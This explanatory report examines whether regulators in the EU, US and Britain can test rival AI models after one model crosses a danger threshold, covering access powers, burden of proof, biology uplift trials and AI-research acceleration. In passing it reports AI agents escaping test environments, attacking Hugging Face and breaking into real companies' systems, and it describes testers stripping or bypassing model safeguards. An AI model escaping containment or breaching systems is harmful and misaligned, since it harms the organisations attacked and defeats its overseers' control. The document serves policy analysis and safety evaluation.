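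A model can also cause harm during a test, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Google Gemini model also got into three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. Developers can fairly insist that a regulator show it can contain a model without safeguards before they hand one over.

### What the EU can demand

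The European Union has the strongest legal powers, at least on paper. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Its AI Office does the day-to-day work.

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a model. It may check whether a provider is meeting its obligations if the documents the provider has supplied are insufficient. It may also investigate EU-wide risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The article does not list a competitor's model crossing a dangerous-capability threshold as a ground, but the second ground seems broad enough to cover it, since it does not strictly require an alert.

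The Commission can then request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. It must give its reasons and a deadline, and it can fine a provider that doesn't comply. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, access may include the model's weights, the machines that host it, and everything the developer's own employees can see. The regulation also requires the provider to remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation, which should cover refusals and filters. The Commission can therefore ask for what Charnock and colleagues call AL3.

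The Commission can require the provider to turn off logging of what the testers do. This stops the provider from learning the test questions and training its next model on them. But Charnock and colleagues recommend recording testers' activity to protect against misuse, and the records can also show when a model has escaped. The Commission could keep the logs itself, where the provider cannot read them.

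It is disputed whether any of this applies to unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and lawyers have argued that this puts models in testing beyond the Commission's reach. The Commission told Soares that providers must assess and reduce risk from the start of a model's large training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, said there was no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation centred on when a product enters the market.

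The first cases may settle the point. After the summer's break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, which also covered external evaluation. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). People familiar with the matter argued that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment even though they happened during internal research.

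A narrow reading would leave a large gap, because the Commission could not test rivals' models before release. If a competitor's equivalent of Astra was still unreleased in August, as Astra itself was, the Commission would have had to wait until that model reached the market, and then try to find any dangerous capabilities before users did.

Even under the broad reading, the Commission depends on what developers report. It has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The AI Office is also small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the office's evaluation unit at 36 staff. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that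 at least 160 people supervise these models by 2030. Outside experts could help, but Christoph describes the pool of qualified ones as even smaller.

### What the US has asked for

Testing in the US is voluntary. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had done so since 2024. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, often on versions with reduced guardrails. This access provides much of AL1 and includes unreleased models, which the EU may be unable to reach.

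But the companies can withdraw at any time, and CAISI can neither compel a company to submit a model nor block the model's release. A company that found a dangerous capability could legally keep the model from CAISI and sell it anyway. Meta and the Chinese developers were not among the five companies.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a separate process for testing models' cyber-attack ability. National security agencies design a classified test, and a model that reaches the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for access for up to 30 days before they release the model to a group of "trusted partners". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the order does not publicly define a covered model or give criteria for choosing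 the partners.

The administration finished the testing framework by its August deadline. The official who announced it gave no immediate details of what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The government was inviting companies to take part but could not require them to (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

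Secrecy helps because developers can't train their models to pass a test they have never seen, and a published test might teach attackers something. But secrecy also makes the framework a poor basis for extending a pause. If the government told Google that its model had the same capability as Astra, Google would need to know what the tasks were and how close the results had to be before it could answer. The framework also covers only hacking, so if the trigger finding were in biology, the government would have only CAISI's voluntary agreements.

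### What Britain can ask for

AISI has produced the most useful public comparisons of rival models, but it also relies on the developers' consent. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had answered Kelly's request for confirmation before he published.

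AISI's loss of access was temporary, since by December it had published results for both of OpenAI's Astra models. But even a few weeks' delay could leave it comparing one company's current model with another's outdated one. AISI would also have little recourse, because it can't compel an American company to hand over a model or overrule the US government.

Open-weight models are the exception in every jurisdiction, because a regulator can fine-tune them, remove their refusals and inspect their activations without asking the developer for access. They are also the models a regulator is least able to recall.

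### Who has to prove what

A regulator's access determines how much it can find out. If the test results are inconclusive, the outcome for the rival depends on who has the burden of proof, which the American proposals assign differently.

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Under that draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Test results for a rival's model could hardly meet this standard alone. Even if a regulator proved that a Google model matched Astra at hacking, the government would still need evidence that a catastrophe was close, such as a failure of Google's safeguards or a group preparing an attack.

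A bill under negotiation in the Senate would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The model would presumably stay off the market during the challenge, but the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. Senator Amy Klobuchar, one of the three leading the talks, said any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

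EU law already lets the Commission keep a model off the EU market in urgent cases, before it opens formal proceedings, if the evidence at first sight shows a breach of the Act and there is a risk of serious damage. A dangerous capability is not in itself a breach, so the Commission would have to find, for example, that the developer had failed to assess or reduce the risk. The developer could still sell the model outside the EU.

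Once one lab's model is found to have crossed the threshold, a stricter rule would presume that every comparable rival model is covered until its developer shows that it lacks the capability. Drug companies bear a similar burden of proof for new drugs.

The rules give different results whenever the evidence is mixed. If a test leaves a 20% chance that a rival has the capability, a government that must prove its case will lose and the rival will remain unrestricted, whereas the presumption would keep the restrictions in place. Restricting the rival then has the lower expected harm if a wrongful clearance does more than four times as much harm as a wrongful restriction.

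The presumption also changes what developers want. If the government has to prove that a capability is present, a developer benefits from a short, shallow test, because an inconclusive result leaves it unrestricted. If the developer has to show that the capability is absent, it benefits from a thorough test that could clear it, so it has a reason to offer fine-tuning access, internal results and its best harness. This matters most in the US and Britain, where testers can't compel access. Putting the burden on the developer is also fairer in one respect, because the developer knows its own model best and can produce the evidence most easily.

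The first argument for making the government prove that a rival model has the dangerous capability is that presuming it does would restrict some developers by mistake. If two of ten rival models have the capability, the presumption also restricts the eight harmless ones until someone tests them. A small developer may wait longest because it has the fewest staff to prepare its case. A strict enough regulator might never accept that a capability is absent, since it could always try another test harness.

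Companies and governments can also abuse a presumption. A leading company could announce a trigger finding when a pause would hurt its competitors more than itself. A government in a dispute with a company could keep the company's model off the market just by declining to clear it. The Next Web reports one such dispute, in which the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

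A regulator could reduce these dangers while keeping the presumption. It could confirm the trigger finding on the reference model before binding anyone else, and quickly release rivals from it if they are far behind. Showing that a rival is far behind may take only a dozen or so runs of each model. The presumption could also lapse after a fixed period if the developer has given full access but the regulator has not finished its tests. With those limits, a short presumption seems better than requiring proof first, provided companies can trust whoever runs the tests.

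### Can companies trust the testers?

That trust is in doubt in the US. By October CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre.

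*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News in November, cited two anonymous former government officials who said CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

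Critics fear that the White House could alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be true, but more influence would not make a comparison of rivals more credible. If testers who answered to Kratsios found against Moonshot, the company could cite his accusation about Kimi K3's training to question their neutrality, however good their work was. AISI's involvement partly protected the test of Kimi K3 from that complaint, and publishing the results let outsiders examine them.

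A related weakness of Executive Order 14409 is that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists argues that no outsider can catch mistakes. The NSA was also using Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web, so it might be judging its own supplier's model against competitors' models.

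The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, carry out the assessments while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Involving them would add time, and they would still depend on the government for funding.

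The EU's rules focus on ties to industry. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had, over at least the previous 12 months, with the company under evaluation or any other provider. Contracts with other providers matter in a test of rivals because a tester paid by Anthropic might gain from a finding against OpenAI. But many people who know how to test these models have worked for or with the companies that build them. The White House pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as CAISI's director, reportedly because of his connection to the company. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave few people able to do the work. If two governments tested the models jointly, published their methods and let each developer challenge the results, a regulator could use experienced testers without requiring rivals to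 trust that the testers are neutral.

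## If one model helps novices with dangerous biology, do its rivals?

Testers can watch a model take over a simulated company network, which is close to the harm they fear. Nobody can run the same kind of test in biology, because it would mean letting untrained people try to make a pathogen. Testers instead combine exam scores, expert opinion and exercises with harmless materials. Based on that evidence, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind warned about their own models within a few months of one another in 2025. The companies mostly described what they could not rule out, which makes their warnings hard to check in a rival's model.

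### What each kind of test measures

A *knowledge test* is an exam that the model takes alone. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). AISI uses two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in chemistry and one in biology. Exams are quick, and a tester can give the same one to every company's model. But experts write the questions, and a novice with a failing experiment may not know what to ask.

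In *expert red-teaming*, specialists spend hours with a model whose safeguards are off, work through a scenario for causing mass harm, and rate how much the model contributed. Anthropic's scale runs from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, for insights that few experts in the world could offer. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the report published with the model in September 2026), biology experts gave the model a median of 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. With so few reviewers, a rival's score could depend on who was on the panel.

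*Planning trials* and *laboratory trials* measure uplift directly by comparing people who have the model and the internet with people who have only the internet. In a planning trial, participants write something, such as a plan or laboratory instructions, and experts or software grade it. In a laboratory trial, they do the physical work using harmless materials.

The size of the uplift depends on the people using the model as well as the model itself. In OpenAI's 2024 planning trial of GPT-4, for example, access to the model raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for biologists with PhDs and 0.25 points for students, though neither gain was statistically significant.

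The measured benefit also depends on the task and the comparison group. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that models gave novices large gains on seven of eight sets of computer-based tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. On the eighth, the group without models scored 0.582 and the group with them 0.534, which is no real difference. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, and they suspect this removed most of the advantage of having a model to find and explain it.

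Users may also fail to get all the help a model could give them. In the same study, models working alone often beat novices working with models. A rival's model could therefore have the same knowledge as the reference model but produce less uplift because its answers are harder to follow, or more uplift because participants already use it at home.

### Findings that rest on not being able to rule it out

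Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures the company applied to Claude Opus 4 in May of that year. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) was a set of protections meant to make a model harder to misuse and its weights harder to steal. Anthropic had prepared them when its previous model did not yet need them. It later called the decision to apply them precautionary, because improved scores meant that it "could no longer confidently rule out" that Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training develop biological weapons.

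Anthropic also had some positive evidence from a planning trial in which biosecurity experts graded novices' work. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said that Opus 4 gave "significantly greater" performance than Google search or earlier models, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. But a better plan does not show that a novice could make a weapon, and Anthropic did not claim that it did.

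OpenAI took a similar position in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse and act on a computer, as "High" in biology. At that level, a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and was acting as a precaution. It treated GPT-5 the same way in August. Also in August, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level, which the company sets below its actual threshold. In November it judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold.

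After more than a year of progress, Anthropic still has not shown that its models pass its threshold for helping people who have basic training, which it now calls CB-1. In the Mythos 5.1 card, it writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes, and it "conservatively" treats its strongest models as having done so. A higher threshold, CB-2, covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of chemical or biological weapon. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, it judged that the model did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 and, in November 2026, on Mythos 5.2.

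A finding is precautionary when the range of plausible uplift spans the threshold, so the developer can neither show the capability nor rule it out. A small or noisy trial has a wide range, which makes this result more likely whatever the model can do. A lab could therefore reach a trigger finding in biology because it measured less precisely than its rivals, whereas with the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles it could reach one because it tried harder.

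This leaves a regulator with little to replicate. After OpenAI's finding about Astra, AISI could test the model on the Zero Energy range and see it succeed, and it can later test a rival on the same range. Opus 4 produced no comparable result against which to measure Google's or OpenAI's models. If a regulator tested those models and was also unsure, they would share Opus 4's status, even though one might help a novice far more than another.

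A regulator could still ask each rival to rule the capability out, to the standard of proof that Anthropic failed to meet. It would need that standard as a number, which companies rarely give. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but objects that nobody outside the company knows what score would have changed that conclusion. In one exercise for that model, teams of specialists used it to design research. No team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic did not say whether a 5 would have changed its conclusion.

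### What the uplift trials found

| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Main result, with 95% interval where published | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, planning (2025) | Novices | Google search, earlier models | "Significantly greater" performance | Claude Opus 4 |
| AISI, writing laboratory instructions | Non-experts | Internet alone | Odds of a feasible result 4.7 times as high (2.8 to 7.9) | Leading models, not named |
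| Zhang and colleagues, computer-based tasks | 57 novices | Internet alone | Odds of a correct answer 4.16 times as high (2.63 to 6.87) | Several developers', used freely |
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory | 153 novices | Internet alone | 5.2% finished, against 6.6%; ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Anthropic's, Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's, used freely |
| Anthropic, expert planning (2026) | 33 biologists with PhDs | Internet alone | Average score 0.64, against 0.37 | Claude Mythos Preview and others |

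The AISI figure comes from its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. It is close to Zhang and colleagues' estimate, considering how different the tasks were. On written work, novices with a model do much better than novices with a search engine, though the absolute gain can still be modest. In Zhang and colleagues' study, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%.

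Zhang and colleagues also report that novices with models beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, whereas the novices had ample time, so this comparison probably overstates how well the novices did relative to the experts.

Planning trials have often been very small. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier uplift studies for using samples of 8 to 10 people. Anthropic has since run trials with trained biologists. In one, a virology trial for Claude Opus 4.5, access to the model nearly doubled scores. These trials are more relevant to CB-2 than to what a novice could do.

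A laboratory study had a very different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They had goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

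Four of the 77 people with models finished the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing human cells, against 55.3% in the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further on average, and a higher share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, their estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times that of the group without models, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

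Several things seem to have held the participants back. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that required detailed work with genetic sequences. Two in five participants with models never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from a description.

METR, one of whose researchers helped run the trial, concludes that the biological risk from AI in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from exam scores. That seems fair, but the trial is much weaker evidence that the models were harmless, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they actually saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

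If a regulator had set its threshold at a doubling of the completion rate, the largest public laboratory trial would have neither shown the capability in these models nor ruled it out, because the interval from 0.24 to 2.62 includes 2. The models tested included Claude Opus 4, the model behind the ASL-3 decision.

AISI's unpublished laboratory work suggests more uplift. AISI reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link on the one task where enough people succeeded to check. The people who use a model most may also be the most determined, so AISI's correlation does not establish that using the model caused their success.

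### Has any trial compared the developers?

None of the trials in the table estimates how much one company's model helps compared with another's. In the two that included several companies' models, participants could switch between them. Zhang and colleagues ran models from three developers on their own on one set of tasks, but counted refusals as zero, so a low score could mean either that a model couldn't do the tasks or that it refused to.

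The closest thing to a comparison is an older study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), in which Mouton and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, gave teams one of two unnamed models. The teams' plans scored slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other, but neither effect was statistically reliable. The teams used the public versions and kept running into refusals, so even a clear difference could have reflected the companies' filters.

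A novice with three companies' models should usually do at least as well as a novice with one, so a pooled trial that puts an upper limit on the uplift from all three together also puts a rough upper limit on the uplift from each. The limit is rough because having several models can also confuse people. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about half the participants with models expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. If novices succeeded in a pooled trial, the regulator would not know which model had caused the success, so the result could not support a finding against any one developer.

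### Why rivals probably do have it

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all issued their warnings between May and August 2025, which suggests that their models could help novices to a similar degree. However, all three warnings were cautious judgements based on similar kinds of test. The timing may mainly show that the three labs ran out of tests their models could fail in the same summer. Once Anthropic had acted, a rival with an ambiguous result also had less to lose by issuing its own warning.

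AISI's results are better evidence, because one team tested many companies' models with the same questions. In mid-2024, AISI first saw a model beat human experts at troubleshooting experiments. By its 2025 report, little more than a year later, every leading model it tested could do so. The first models able to write feasible instructions for certain experiments appeared in late 2024, and AISI confirmed some of those instructions in a laboratory.

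These results can't show that any two rivals are equal, because AISI names no developers and says it did not intend to compare them. Models that beat the experts can also differ widely, since the best scored almost 90% higher than the experts did. Still, the pattern has a plausible explanation. Help with written biology draws on published science and general reasoning, which all the leading developers train their models to handle, unless one has deliberately filtered hazardous biology out of its training data.

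### Why a regulator should hesitate

The laboratory evidence is old. Four leading models came out while the trial by Hong and colleagues was running, and a regulator would now be asking about models several generations newer. Mythos 5.1's scores suggest that today's models contain more knowledge, but nobody has published a laboratory trial of comparable size that tests whether they help novices more.

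Exams are now of little use for ranking the best models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which includes questions about images, experts average 0.221. Anthropic reports 0.59 for Mythos 5, 0.58 for Mythos 5.1 and 0.55 for Opus 5. On an earlier version of the test, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56, so updating the test reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and similar differences between Claude and a rival would not be meaningful either. The company also plans to drop another automated test because it doubts that a high score means the model's designs would work.

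Models from the same developer can differ too. Anthropic thinks Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, and that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. These judgements concern different kinds of attacker, so they can't be compared directly, but Anthropic does describe Sonnet 5 as the less capable model. A regulator that extended a finding about Mythos 5 to every model on the market would probably include some that don't warrant it.

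Even equally capable models may give a novice very different amounts of help, because their safeguards differ. AISI asked its experts to find a way around two systems' biology safeguards. The first took them 10 minutes with a publicly known method. The second, released six months later, took more than 7 hours and required a new method. AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists such attacks.

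A developer can change the safeguards without changing the model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests in August 2026, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology that could be turned to harm. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, and approved organisations can apply for Mythos. If a regulator tested the released products, it could find that Fable gives less uplift than a rival's model and Mythos gives more.

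Testing with the safeguards off avoids this problem, but removing them is not entirely simple. Anthropic ran some of its tests of Mythos 5.1 on an earlier version trained without safeguards, which still sometimes refused biology tasks or underperformed on them. Anthropic suspects that some of the model's weaknesses were worse in that version than in the finished one.

On this evidence, a regulator could reasonably presume that a precautionary finding about one leading model applies to other leading models of about the same age, because their developers probably can't rule the capability out either. The regulator could not conclude that those models help novices to the same degree. The presumption is also weaker for CB-2, because no expert panel has yet judged any of Anthropic's models to have the ability it covers, and the first model to reach it might be well ahead of its rivals.

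### What a head-to-head trial would need

A trial comparing two companies' models would need to randomly assign participants to at least three groups: the internet alone, the internet plus the reference model, and the internet plus the rival model. Without the internet-only group, two models that both gave no uplift would look equally dangerous. A trial without that group would probably have produced this misleading result in the summer of 2025, since even the pooled models did not raise the completion rate.

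The trial would also need many more people. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with models, a difference of 21.6 percentage points. If the rival has to preserve at least half of that effect, as drug regulators often require, the margin is 10.8 points. By the same calculation as for the cyber ranges, each model then needs about 255 participants. With an internet group of the same size, the total is about 765, five times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. If completion rates were as low as the ones they observed, there would be hardly any effect to preserve.

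METR estimates that the original trial cost $1.9 million and says that adding another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited the participants. That is true when all participants can use every model. Comparing models requires a separate group for each rival, and therefore more people, laboratory space and supervision. METR considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. The first trial required four people to work full-time for over a year.

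A regulator could reduce the number of participants needed by starting with written tasks. Suppose a fifth of the internet group can write feasible laboratory instructions, and the reference model multiplies the odds of success by 4.7, as in AISI's study. About 54% of the people using the model would then succeed, and testing whether a rival preserves at least half of that effect would take about 106 people per model. Participants could also alternate between models on different tasks, as ten participants in Zhang and colleagues' study alternated between working with and without models. This would prevent one unusually able group from deciding the result. The regulator could then reserve laboratory tests for rivals whose written results are close to the reference model's. It should count the steps people complete there as well as how many people finish, because step counts in the 2025 trial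 showed differences that the completion rate did not.

Participants would need equal help in using each model. The four-hour introduction in the 2025 trial was deliberately neutral between companies, but many people already know ChatGPT. The testers could put both models behind one plain interface and hide their names. Zhang and colleagues point out that there is no placebo for access to a model, so participants always know whether they have one. Hiding the names would at least keep them from knowing which model they have, removing a bias that is unavoidable when comparing a model with the internet. To approximate a more capable attacker, the testers could pair each participant with someone skilled at getting good answers from models, as Anthropic did for biologists in its planning exercises.

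The testers would have to fix the model versions at the start, and the trial would take months, so the companies would probably be selling newer models by the end. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year, on several models at once, and using the results to check whether quicker tests can be trusted between trials. It thinks a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable for a closed model if misuse is unlikely, because the developer can tighten the safeguards when the results arrive. It makes an exception for irreversible releases. For an open-weight rival, the regulator would have to decide before the weights were released, using only written tests if the laboratory results were not ready.

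## Can a threshold about speeding up AI research be tested on rivals?

To test a model's cyber-attack ability, testers give it a network to break into and see how far it gets. That approach does not work for Anthropic's threshold on AI research, because a company can meet the threshold before any of its models does. Anthropic wrote on 9 November 2026 that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, and wrote the next day that the company had met it.

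Anthropic worries about faster AI research because it could make every other threat on its list develop very quickly. The threshold also defines which models count as "highly capable", and Anthropic's promises to delay depend on that definition.

### Two routes to the threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second, "dramatic acceleration", requires that Anthropic observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at double the previous rate. It must also be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automating research or engineering, rather than from hiring or more computing power, so that even greater acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

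Doubling the rate means making two years' progress at the old pace in one year. Anthropic's example starts with a year in which a developer uses three times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these are like having nine times the computing power. Two years at that pace bring a gain of 9 × 9, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold one. In general, if the yearly gain was $G_0$ and is now $G_1$, the acceleration is

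$$a = \frac{\ln G_1}{\ln G_0},$$

and the threshold is $a = 2$.

Automating research does not directly give a company more chips. If computing power still only triples in a year, reaching a total gain of 81 times requires algorithms to become 27 times as efficient, which would have taken three years at the old rate.

Anthropic changed the baseline in July 2026. In version 3.1, it compared its rate of progress only with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 adds a comparison with the fastest progress it sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Under the old wording, a company whose progress was steady or slowing could have met the threshold if it estimated that its progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic decided this should not count, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating. It conceded that the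 threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Anthropic's finding

Anthropic disclosed its finding in an S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the filing. On 26 October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November it added that it had missed one this way before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

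The policy says Anthropic may "observe or expect" a doubling, so an expected doubling counts. There is good reason for this, because by the time benchmark scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind them is already finished. But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a score, and Zinner points out that Anthropic did not state which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

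OpenAI's finding was about a specific model, Astra, which a regulator could compare with rivals' models. In the last version of the filing, Anthropic dropped a line stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, but it did not name a model that exceeded it. Without a reference model, a regulator would have to compare companies' rates of progress.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

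The best outside evidence about Anthropic's rate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about fifteen employees. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes benchmark scores for internal models, measurements from different stages of training, the computing power used in each stage, analyses of how much AI was speeding up work, and forecasts for a future model.

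METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). An outside team spent eleven weeks investigating this threshold using records and interviews.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark evidence is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests into one score.

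| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, October 2026 | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's calculation from Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 |

The interval for the main analysis includes 2, so the benchmark evidence alone would not show whether the company had crossed the threshold. Testing each model more often would help only a little. The interval covers uncertainty in the models' scores but not the choice of models in the analysis, and a regulator cannot increase the limited number of models a company trains in a year the way it can pay for another 200 runs on a cyber range.

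The figure of 1.4 fits poorly with Anthropic's finding. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said this could be because the scores for Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Brinsa adds that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is relevant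 to Anthropic's requirement that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and improving capabilities.

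Anthropic's reason for the redactions is believable, since a competitor could learn a lot from knowing which techniques had worked. But the redactions create a problem for any rule that extends to rivals, because a competitor facing a pause would want to see the evidence for the original finding, and Anthropic is least willing to show that evidence to competitors.

Even well-informed people disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed it, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the progress observed by November was enough. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment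 or see the unredacted version.

### Why testing the rival's model is not enough

Suppose two companies have identical models. One gives its model access to its code and training tools, and has enough spare chips to run every experiment the model sets up. The other only lets its staff use the model as a chat assistant. The first company might double its rate of progress while the second barely speeds up, even though any test of the models would give the same result for both.

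An Anthropic researcher told METR, according to Brinsa, that setting up a test of a single idea used to take a day or two, so staff left some experiments undone. With AI's help, the researcher said, they now test many more ideas. That gain depends on having chips to run the experiments and staff who can tell which results are worth pursuing.

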